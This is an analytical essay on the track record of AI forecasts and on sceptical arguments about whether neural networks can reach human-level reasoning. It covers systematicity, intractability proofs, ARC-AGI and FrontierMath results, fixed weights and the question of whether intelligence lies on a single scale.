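People remember these forecasts partly because they were extravagant. In a 1972 survey that Muehlhauser cites, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. Machines had not reached that level when the fifty years ended in 2022, so roughly four in ten were right, at a time when the field was supposedly overconfident because of its successes.

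One of the most damning quotations may be false. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this, and the reporter's careless mistake of calling Alan Turing "Ronald" makes a misquotation more plausible.

Muehlhauser is less convincing when he defends Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. He points out that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as face-to-face service. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people would have it in some jobs even if machines were better at every job. Simon could therefore have expected this and still meant his claim literally.

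Mitchell describes the history of AI as a repeating cycle of overconfidence and disappointment. Muehlhauser's research supports this for the years from 1956 to 1973. But he found that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, rule-based programs that companies could use for narrow tasks, and that few experts then spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, though Japan's Fifth Generation project, which Mitchell discusses, did aim higher. So there may have been only one big wave of failed predictions about human-level AI before deep learning, which is not enough to establish a pattern. That wave still shows that leading researchers can be badly wrong about how much their own first results mean.

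### Why forecasters go wrong

Mitchell attributes overconfidence to four mistakes. The first is the first-step fallacy, which is to treat an early success as a step towards general AI, as some admirers of Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3 did. Another is to assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Go is very hard for people, but it proved easier for machines than charades, which requires acting and understanding what other people are thinking.

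The third mistake Mitchell describes is one that the computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out in 1976, when he made fun of programmers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested calling such a part G0034 and then trying to convince someone that it understands anything. Mitchell extends the point to tests. A machine that outscores people on a "reading comprehension" test may have found statistical shortcuts to the answers, and the name of the test hides this. The last mistake she describes is to think that intelligence is all in the brain, so that enough computing power and the right software would reproduce it. She argues that human intelligence is bound up with the body, the emotions and a sense of self.

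Her examples of supposed first steps led to different results. Nobody has built general AI on Deep Blue or Watson, but OpenAI developed the approach behind GPT-3 into the far more capable GPT-4. Calling a system a first step toward human-level AI is therefore poor evidence that it is one, though the claim is sometimes correct. Her argument about the body is weaker than the others because her evidence concerns how people think, and she would need a further argument to show that a machine without a body could not do research.

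Brooks (2017), a roboticist who used to run MIT's large AI laboratory, lists seven errors, some of which overlap with Mitchell's:

- overestimating a technology in the short run and underestimating it in the long run;
- treating future AI as magic, with no limits;
- inferring a general competence from one performance;
- being misled by words such as "learn", which cover much more in people than in machines;
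- assuming that exponential growth will continue;
- imagining that advanced AI will arrive in a world that is otherwise unchanged;
- expecting machines and factories to change as fast as websites do.

His example of exponential growth is the iPod. The storage that $400 bought doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The top iPhone in 2017 had 256 gigabytes, because hardly anybody needed more room for music.

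The error about competence matters most here because it explains how the first-step fallacy starts. If a person says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can safely assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. Brooks wrote that the image-labelling systems of 2017 had "no chance" of answering such questions, and he was surely right. People impressed by the labels were crediting the systems with everything a human labeller would know.

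Brooks also wrote that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He took this as a sign that AI was far from writing better AI than people do. His observation about code was probably accurate at the time, but it was out of date within a few years. Language models now write, explain and correct programs far longer than a page, and versions that accept images can answer the Frisbee questions too. Teachers judge first-month students by what they can do with a program, and the models met that standard long ago, even if one could argue that they still don't really understand the code.

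Brooks therefore greatly overestimated the distance. He considered the success of deep learning "an isolated event" that nobody had foreseen and that gave no reason to expect further gains of the same size. The transformer appeared in the same year as his essay. This does not strictly contradict him, since he had allowed for more such events, but his readers would hardly have expected the next one so soon.

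### Papert's reply and the sceptics' own record

Dreyfus first made his case in a 1965 paper that compared AI to alchemy. The argument has recently become popular again, and Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* recounts Papert's reply to it. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of getting nearly all his facts wrong and of treating the difficulties of particular programs as absolute obstacles for every possible program.

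One of Papert's examples is the time a computer needs to find an item in a long list. Dreyfus wrote as if the computer had to check every item in turn, but if the list is in alphabetical order, a program can look at the middle item, discard the half that cannot contain the target, and repeat. It can find one item among a million this way in about 20 steps. Dreyfus had taken the failure of the most obvious method as proof that the problem had no solution.

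Papert also objected that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if the tasks were too much for the machines of the 1960s, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage them. This was a good point, especially for neural networks, because deep learning could not have succeeded without the enormous later fall in the price of computing.

A year later Papert came close to making the same mistake himself. In *Perceptrons*, he and Minsky proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights have severe limits, and gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending the idea to many layers would be sterile. They called this a question for further research, but few people took it up, and according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, almost everyone in AI assumed neural networks were finished.

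Dreyfus's specific predictions have held up poorly. *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"* (White, 2019) summarises his 1965 view that chess and Go were only partly open to machines, because a player has to grasp the whole position before deciding which features matter. He thought machines could not, even in principle, recognise distorted patterns or translate metaphorical language. Papert reported that a chess program beat Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press. Machines went on to beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a Go champion in 2016, and neural networks now do much of the pattern recognition and translation he ruled out. His defenders can say that he was talking about symbolic programs, and that networks succeeded by recognising patterns, just as he thought people do. That defence applies to translation and perhaps Go, but not to chess, because the program that beat the world champion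 was a search program of the kind he had in mind.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh studied Dreyfus's criticism as one of five cases. They were impressed by how much an outsider had got right about the AI of 1965, often for the right reasons, but thought he pushed his predictions too far and failed to foresee that researchers would find new methods. That seems fair. He deserves more credit for his reasons than for his pessimism, because someone who predicts that every new method will fail will usually be right, even if they know nothing about the methods.

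### Telling a real first step from a false one

The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 lasted twelve seconds. It was a step towards flying across the Atlantic, which two aviators did nonstop in 1919, but not towards reaching the moon, because a propeller needs air to push against. A good engineer who understood how aeroplanes fly could have predicted both in 1903. Similar predictions are possible for very simple networks, since the proof about XOR shows in advance that they can't learn it. But there is no comparable theory of what large networks can learn, or of what general intelligence requires. Mitchell repeats an old comparison of AI with alchemy, in which people mix things and see what happens.

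Without such a theory, the best sign of a real first step is probably improvement on tasks that nobody trained the system for. Making Deep Blue better at chess did not make it better at anything else, and expert systems failed on cases outside their rules. A language model trained to predict text can also translate, summarise and write programs, and larger models have generally been better at all of these. The earlier dead ends never produced this kind of success, so it should raise confidence much more than a victory at chess did. However, it is hard to find tasks that are new to a model whose training data includes much of what people have written.

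Another sign that a method leads to human-level AI is that it keeps improving without new principles. Neural networks have a mixed record on this test. Scale accounts for much of the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but many of the later gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If every stage needs a new idea, continued progress depends on researchers finding more of them. It is not unreasonable to expect that they will, since they have found several, but the ideas arrive too irregularly to predict when the next will come. Twenty-six years passed between the revival of backpropagation and the 2012 ImageNet contest, but only five more before the transformer.

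Papert asked how much progress would refute Dreyfus's claim that AI had stagnated, and Dreyfus had not said. The same question applies to the first-step fallacy. If the charge is only that past success does not guarantee future success, nothing short of human-level AI could refute it, but it applies equally to every forecast, including an engineer's forecast that a new bridge will hold. Ordinary evidence can count against the stronger charge that a promising method is probably a dead end.

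Suppose again that a method starts with a 10% chance of being a real path to human-level AI. Researchers then test it on five new kinds of task. A real path would pass each test 90% of the time, and a dead end would pass 50% of the time. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds that the method is a real path by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. Five passes raise those odds from 1:9 to about 2.1:1, or a probability of 68%, even though the method is still far from human-level AI. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If all five measure much the same thing, such as skill at problems whose answers a program can check, they provide little more evidence than one test, and a single pass raises the probability only to 17%.

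It also matters who chooses the tests, and when. Enthusiasts tend to pick tasks that their systems are about to master, and sceptics can always think of another task once systems have mastered the last one. Brooks's examples were valuable because he published them before any system could pass. When systems later passed, their success was evidence against his view of how far AI had to go. But handling a page of code or a photo of a Frisbee game is still much easier than completing a research project that takes months.

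## Can neural networks reason and generalise as human-level AI must?

A scientist who works on a problem for months must combine familiar ideas in new ways, make sense of unexpected results and remember which approaches have failed. Critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks are the wrong kind of machine for this, and some claim to have proved it. Their objection goes further than the charge of a first-step fallacy, because if they are right, neural networks will never reach human level, however much compute developers buy.

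### Systematicity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that human abilities come in clusters. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. The classical theory explains it easily, because a mind that has separate symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a rule for combining them, has everything it needs to understand both sentences.

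Connectionism offers no such guarantee. Someone could build a network with one unit for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John", and train only one of them. Since connectionism allows such a network, it does not explain why anyone who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other. A connectionist could rule the network out by wiring in symbols and rules for combining them, but Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the result would just be a classical machine implemented in a neural network.

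This is a strong argument about how to explain human minds, but a weak one about what networks can do, because training may produce an ability that the design does not guarantee. Engineers also have no reason to mind if their network turns out to implement a classical machine. For human-level AI, the question is how systematic the behaviour of trained networks is.

The early networks did not settle this question. Pinker and Prince thought that the past-tense network of 1986 had failed in practice, because it made mistakes on unfamiliar regular verbs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Gary Marcus similarly argued that Elman's network could not extend its grammar to new words, although it handled new sentences perfectly when they used only the 23 words in its vocabulary. A person who has heard "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip" can complete "a dax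 is a …" without knowing what a dax is. But if a network has a separate unit for each word, training on roses and tulips does nothing to link the input unit for "dax" to the output unit for "dax". Steven Phillips replied in 2002 that classical systems are no better in this respect.

Paul Smolensky had meanwhile shown how a network could represent who loves whom. Suppose the pattern of activity for John is (1, 2) and the pattern for Mary is (3, 1). Adding the two patterns gives (4, 3) for both sentences, so the sum loses the difference between them. Smolensky's method, the tensor product, also gives each role a pattern, such as (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the loved. The network multiplies each number in a person's pattern by each number in the pattern for that person's role, and adds up the resulting grids:

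| Sentence | Column for the lover | Column for the loved |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The grids for the two sentences differ, and multiplying either grid by (1, 0), the pattern for the lover role, recovers the person who fills that role. Any person can fill either role, so a network that can represent one sentence can represent the other. Smolensky designed this scheme by hand, so it proves that networks can be systematic without showing that training makes them systematic.

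Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested that in 2023 with an invented language. Some of its words stood for coloured circles and others for ways of combining them. For instance, if "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles. They showed 25 people 14 examples and asked them to translate 10 new instructions. The people's answers followed the rules 80.7% of the time. Lake and Baroni also trained a small transformer on 100,000 short exercises, each with a different invented grammar. Memorising what a word meant in one exercise was useless in the next, so the network had to learn to work out meanings from a few examples. Its answers then followed the rules 82.4% of the time, while GPT-4's did so 58% of the time at best.

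This result refutes the claim that networks cannot generalise systematically, but it shows how much that ability can depend on training. Lake and Baroni trained their network on exactly the skill they tested. On another benchmark, a network trained in the same way got every command wrong when the correct answer was longer than any in its training.

Large language models show a similar mixture. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it might correctly name Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is very close to understanding "John loves Mary" without understanding "Mary loves John". Yet models easily reverse the fact if it appears in the prompt, so their stored knowledge is less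 systematic than their handling of text they are given.

Irrelevant details can also mislead language models. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave models a problem in which someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such details cut the accuracy of o1-preview, one of the best models at the time, by 17.5 percentage points. Pupils make this mistake too, and newer models are much better at mathematics. Still, an AI research assistant that often made this mistake would need close supervision.

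### A proof that human-level AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much more ambitious objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that no practical method can create human-like or human-level AI by learning from examples, whether it uses neural networks or anything else. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy", which looks human until someone tests it properly.

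The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation s together with something a human might do in it, with no errors in the data. She can use any learning method, present or future. From the examples she has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

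probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ contains those a human might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can be small, but it must not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. If there are two possible behaviours, only one of them human-like, and n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n, then A has to be right 51% of the time. The method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

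To show that this modest task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples of a string x followed by a single bit y, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most size k predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. The puzzle is to find out which. It sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable, which means that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of n. (Like most such results, this one assumes some unproven conjectures that nearly all computer scientists believe.) The proof then runs as follows:

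1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has an efficient learning method, M.
2. Give M the examples from the puzzle, with x as the situation and y as the human behaviour.
3. Run M many times and test each program it produces on fresh examples. If a perfect program exists, M will very probably produce one that clearly beats chance. If no program can beat chance, M's programs cannot either.
4. M therefore solves the puzzle efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So M does not exist.

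The testing in step 3 takes little computation. With 40,000 fresh examples, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is a quarter of a percentage point, so a program that is right 51% of the time is easy to distinguish from one that guesses.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in step 2. M was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples can come from almost any source, including sources unrelated to people. A method could therefore work very well on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle. To reach the contradiction, M would have to work on every source that a computer can efficiently sample from, and Dr. Ingenia doesn't need a method that powerful.

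Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out things machines can already do. Every step still follows if "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet" replaces "human behaviour", yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The same argument would prove that no machine can learn the trivial task of telling whether an image is darker or brighter than average grey. The theorem shows only that some sources are too hard to learn from, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

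Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players nearly always follow the rules of chess, and English speakers mostly put their words in a recognisable order. A learning method can exploit such structure if it has the right inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. For example, image-recognition networks are usually designed on the assumption that a useful feature can appear anywhere in a picture. This assumption helps greatly with photographs but would be useless for cracking a code.

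Defenders of the proof could reply that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including ones that scramble their input beyond recognition, so some human behaviour would be unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that the procedure may become learnable if the data include the written steps. Without those steps, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason. No machine can predict the message that someone encrypts with a secret random key, but no other person can either, and nobody would conclude that that other person lacks human-level intelligence.

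Even a sound version of the theorem would not support the forecast about the next few decades. Intractability describes how quickly the required computation grows as situations become longer, but not how much is required at the length that matters. Predicting the next token of human text is one way of choosing a human-like behaviour, and language models do it vastly better than chance with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that these situations are still too simple. But to show that human-level situations are out of reach, they would need an estimate of the computation those situations require, which the theorem does not provide.

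The singularity hypothesis also does not require human-like behaviour, since a system could be very bad at imitating human conversation and still discover a better training method. Van Rooij and colleagues extend their claim to individual abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving, but the broader claim depends on the same proof.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they involve. Some sceptics claim that no computer could produce human-level language. Others claim that the computation would take too long, that language models cannot represent what is needed, or that human language is not a computational process at all. Surprisingly many of the arguments turn out to be about learning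 instead. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models lack a world model, an internal model of how the world works and responds to actions. A large enough network could represent one in principle, but, as with systematicity, only experiments can show whether it can learn one from a feasible amount of data.

The same paper argues against the view that no physical process could produce human-level language in a reasonable time. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced people. Unless a central conjecture of computer science is false, anyone who holds that view must say that this was an astronomically unlikely accident. The argument counters a claim of outright intractability, but it doesn't show that a company could afford the computation. Cotra estimates that evolution may have needed about 10⁴¹ operations, which would be tractable in the mathematical sense but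 still far too expensive.

### Is the brain too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion without a theorem about learning. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), they argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a predictive model of that system. In their view, no such model is possible, because the brain is a complex system and mathematics cannot model complex systems well enough to predict what they will do. They conclude that human-level AI is impossible, and that the singularity is therefore impossible too.

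Landgrebe and Smith argue that ordinary statistics fails for complex systems for two reasons. Averaging over time or space loses essential information about these systems, and their next step depends on a long history, not just the last step or two. In a conversation, for example, a remark can depend on something a friend said years ago. Landgrebe and Smith therefore think that no collection of training data could be adequate for language. Their view implies that Dr. Ingenia's perfect supply of examples, which van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument, is itself impossible.

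Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, gives the most detailed reply in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He notes that Landgrebe and Smith mostly establish that no known type of mathematics fits complex systems. To prove impossibility, they would also have to show that nobody can invent a type that does. He suspects that they have not considered every option even among existing methods. They list three kinds of logic that a computer can handle, and he names three more.

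Rapaport also denies that AI needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have it either. A car that causes fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system works internally, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. AI researchers usually want simulation, and their systems only need to fall within the range of human abilities, not match any particular person.

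Predicting a system is also different from building another system of the same kind. Forecasters cannot predict the weather on a given day three months ahead, yet a computer model can generate realistic weather for that day. Similarly, a program might reason as well as a person without predicting what any actual person will think next. The premise that engineers must emulate the brain therefore looks like the weakest part of the argument. It was already doubtful when Deep Blue won at chess by a method no human player uses.

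Landgrebe and Smith also treat mastery of language as a test of general intelligence, calling it both necessary and sufficient. The fluent conversation of language models has since made this position awkward. If that fluency counts as mastery, the models have the general intelligence that Landgrebe and Smith consider impossible for machines. If not, the two have to explain what the models lack in a way that critics can test.

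Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, makes the more modest claim that current neural networks are a poor basis for artificial general intelligence. His standard is higher than human-level AI, because his definition requires a system to surpass people at every intellectual task. But he gives a good example of how brittle a successful network can be. DeepMind's AlphaStar trained for the equivalent of 200 years of human play and beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. At first, though, it could play only one of the game's three races and only on maps it already knew, whereas even weak human players can cope with a new map.

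### Puzzles that are new to the machine

AlphaStar's trouble with unfamiliar maps suggests that networks do well only where their training has prepared them. *Deep Learning with Python*, a textbook co-written by the AI researcher François Chollet, makes this objection to language models. It says that these models contain millions of small text-processing programs acquired from their training data, and that prompts make them reuse these programs. A model is therefore "helpless", according to the textbook, when it faces a problem that has no direct equivalent in the data.

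Chollet designed a test of this in 2019, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, the second grid might be a copy of the first with the largest shape painted red. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every square right. Since each puzzle has its own rule, memorising the answers to old puzzles does not help. The puzzles require hardly any knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and most people find them fairly easy.

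ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came out in 2025. In May of that year the best language models scored about 3%. By September 2026 OpenAI had reported a score of 95%. This is the company's own figure, so it deserves a little more caution than a score measured by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. But even if the true score were 10 points lower, it would be wrong to call the models "helpless".

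ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games that have no instructions. A player has to discover by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Humans can solve every game, but according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI system scored 0.5% at release. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

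The two results differ because of the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and sends its actions back. The foundation uses its standard harness to compare models from different companies, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with the earlier scores. The 99.9% result came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model retains from earlier in the game. Since both tests took place at the same time, the difference shows how much performance depends on the way a system stores and retrieves its own experience, not progress over time.

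The rapid rise is strong evidence that language models can handle some novelty, but weaker evidence that they can handle a new kind of problem when they first encounter it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original ARC puzzles, yet a preview version of it scored only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when that test was released. Once a new format is public, developers can train their models on similar games, even if the games used for scoring stay secret. The high scores therefore show that developers can train models to master a new format within months, whereas a person can usually master one in an afternoon.

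This gap matters for research, which regularly produces problems in a format nobody has practised. But it does not have to be permanent. If developers train a model on enough different formats, it may be better prepared for a new one, just as practice on 100,000 invented grammars prepared Lake and Baroni's network for another. A better test of progress would be leading models' scores on the day a new version of ARC comes out.

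### New mathematics

Mathematical research is a harder test of novelty, because nobody can look up the proof of a new theorem. The research organisation Epoch AI assembled FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of problems that can take specialists a very long time. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, and that Epoch now considers the test exhausted. However, people had already chosen these problems, stated them precisely and worked out the answers.

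Previously unknown results would be more impressive. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from an unreleased model, which was also behind the company's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to The Next Web, the manuscripts include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

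Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Anyone can run this check without trusting OpenAI or the model. But Lean verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A mathematician still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, and that the theorem is new and worth proving.

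The manuscripts without Lean proofs have no such protection, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors. Specialists can take months to check a difficult proof, so they cannot have examined more than a small part of the collection in the day since it appeared. The total of 722 is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model attempted, or how much people helped it to choose them. It would be a mistake either to treat all 722 as established theorems or to dismiss them all as recombined training data. If even a modest share turn out to be correct and new, a system based on neural networks will have done original work in a field that symbolic AI researchers once regarded as their own.

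### Can a machine with fixed weights improve itself?

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so it does not learn from the conversations it has afterwards. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology at the University of Sydney, object on these grounds that a trained model cannot improve itself. Bostrom, who takes the prospect of an intelligence explosion much more seriously, also notes that today's systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. Sublime makes a similar ability one of his criteria for general intelligence, because a machine without it may repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

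The premise is broadly true of today's language models, but the conclusion does not affect the singularity hypothesis, because Good's argument does not require a machine to alter itself. A model with fixed weights can write training software, run experiments and prepare exercises for a successor with different weights. Similarly, people can build AI even though they cannot redesign their own brains.

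Fixed weights still limit how short the generation time can get, because each successor needs a training run. If a run takes three months and each new model doubles the efficiency of AI software, ten doublings take two and a half years, unless the models also find a way to shorten training. Some improvements, such as a faster way of running an existing model, avoid this delay.

A more serious problem arises within each generation. A human researcher gets better at a project over months, and a model that could not do so might never be good enough to design its successor. But a model with fixed weights can still learn in some ways. Lake and Baroni's network learned new words from 14 examples without changing its weights, because the examples were part of its input. A language model can similarly read notes on its earlier attempts. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that managing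 such material better can greatly improve performance, at least over the course of a game.

Notes work better for facts than for skills. Nobody becomes a good pianist by reading a diary of someone else's piano lessons, and some of what a scientist learns in the laboratory may also be impossible to learn from notes. Developers could instead keep updating a model's weights, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It is not yet clear whether notes are enough for a project of several months. If they are not, the lack of continual learning could delay the first AI that can replace human researchers, though it would not prevent an intelligence explosion afterwards.

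### Do systems with tools count as a success for connectionism?

Many of the most impressive systems combine neural networks with other software. Language models write and run programs, look things up, and submit proofs to Lean, a clear example of symbolic AI. A symbolic AI researcher could fairly argue that connectionism doesn't deserve all the credit for what these systems can do.

The question already arose with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated each player's chances of winning, while a separate procedure, tree search, explored how the game might continue. Sublime describes this combination clearly, but his family tree of AI systems puts modern game-playing programs in the neural-network branch, with no symbolic ancestors. That can't be quite right, since Deep Blue and its predecessors already searched through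 trees of possible moves.

One can measure the contribution of search by removing it. In 2017 DeepMind reported an Elo rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned entirely by playing against itself. Its network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, was rated 3,055. Under the Elo formula, a difference of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of

10^(2,130 ÷ 400), or about 200,000 to 1,

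in favour of the version with search. Search made a huge difference, then, but the network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Earlier Go programs had used tree search without such a network and never came close to that level. The success required both parts, and the network was the part that had been missing.

The same seems roughly true of mathematics. Lean can check a proof but is little help in finding one, and a network can suggest a proof but may be wrong. Whether a system that combines them counts as connectionist is partly a matter of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests about symbolic processing in the brain. People still credit human mathematicians with their proofs even though they rely on paper and computers. These systems are therefore a success for neural networks as a technology, but less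 of one for the view that networks alone are enough for intelligence.

The singularity hypothesis doesn't depend on whether success comes from the network alone or from the whole system, but the argument from neural networks has to change slightly. Its conclusion about human level should refer to systems built around networks. Neither the analogy with the brain nor the scaling laws fully support that conclusion, because both concern the network alone. Progress may also be uneven, because Lean can reject a faulty proof within minutes, but no program can check in advance whether an idea for an AI experiment is worth months of expensive compute.

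## What do the rising curves measure, and how far can they be extended?

A chart of the intelligence explosion plots intelligence against time. Thorstad disputes the predicted growth but accepts, for the sake of argument, that intelligence is a single quantity that can be plotted. That assumption can also be doubted. If a system has no overall level of intelligence, then intelligence can't be growing exponentially, though many other things about AI may be.

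### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

Forecasters often rank AI systems on a single line from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that AI systems do not move along such a line. She calls chatbots "savant systems", which far exceed people at some tasks and fall well below them at others. To match an ordinary person's abilities, a chatbot would have to get worse at some tasks and better at others. Schneider therefore warns that anyone who expects humanlike machines to arrive before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

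The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take the objection further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They deny that intelligence has a well-defined maximum against which every system could be given an overall level, the way hikers on different routes up a mountain all pass the three-quarter mark. Someone could agree with Schneider and still believe in such a level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments, and nobody has a principled way to weight the enormous number of possible goals and environments.

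When an overall score is a weighted average of several abilities, the weights can decide which system ranks higher. Suppose system A scores 90 out of 100 for mathematics and 30 for working out what its users want, while system B scores 60 and 55. With equal weights, A wins by 60 to 57.5. If mathematics counts for 40% and understanding users for 60%, B wins by 57 to 54.

IQ tests do not solve the problem of measuring general intelligence in AI. In people, a high score may go together with a wider set of abilities, but the same need not be true of AI systems. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this is clearly not enough to show human-level general intelligence.

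They call the intelligence of machines "strange", in contrast to the "familiar" intelligence of beings that think as we do. One of their examples is adversarial images, in which a slight change to a picture can make a network mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics conclude that the network never understood strawberries. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that networks respond to such images consistently, using features that people cannot see. People make perceptual mistakes too, as optical illusions show. On this view, we can't infer low intelligence from a bizarre mistake, or broad ability from an excellent score on one kind of task. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger Zvi, describes a similar mixture in a recent OpenAI model, which solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

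This is a good argument against putting one number on intelligence in general. It is a much weaker argument against the singularity hypothesis, because the feedback loop requires growth only in the abilities that AI research uses. A system that confuses strawberries with poodles might still find a better way to train its successor. Research also provides a way to weigh abilities against each other, which general intelligence lacks. However many abilities a project requires, one can measure how long it takes to reach a fixed result, such as halving the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, and each ability matters to the extent that it shortens that time.

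Abilities are uneven within AI research too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models. If a project needs all three, people still have to do much of the work, and the time they take may limit how fast the project goes.

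Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe a set of tasks relevant to AI research in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An average could therefore rise even if one of the abilities it includes barely improves.

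The singularity hypothesis also includes the claim that humanity's fate will rest largely with machines. Research ability alone might not bring that about. A system that was brilliant at improving neural networks but useless at everything else could not run an economy or win a war, though it might design a system that could.

### Time horizons

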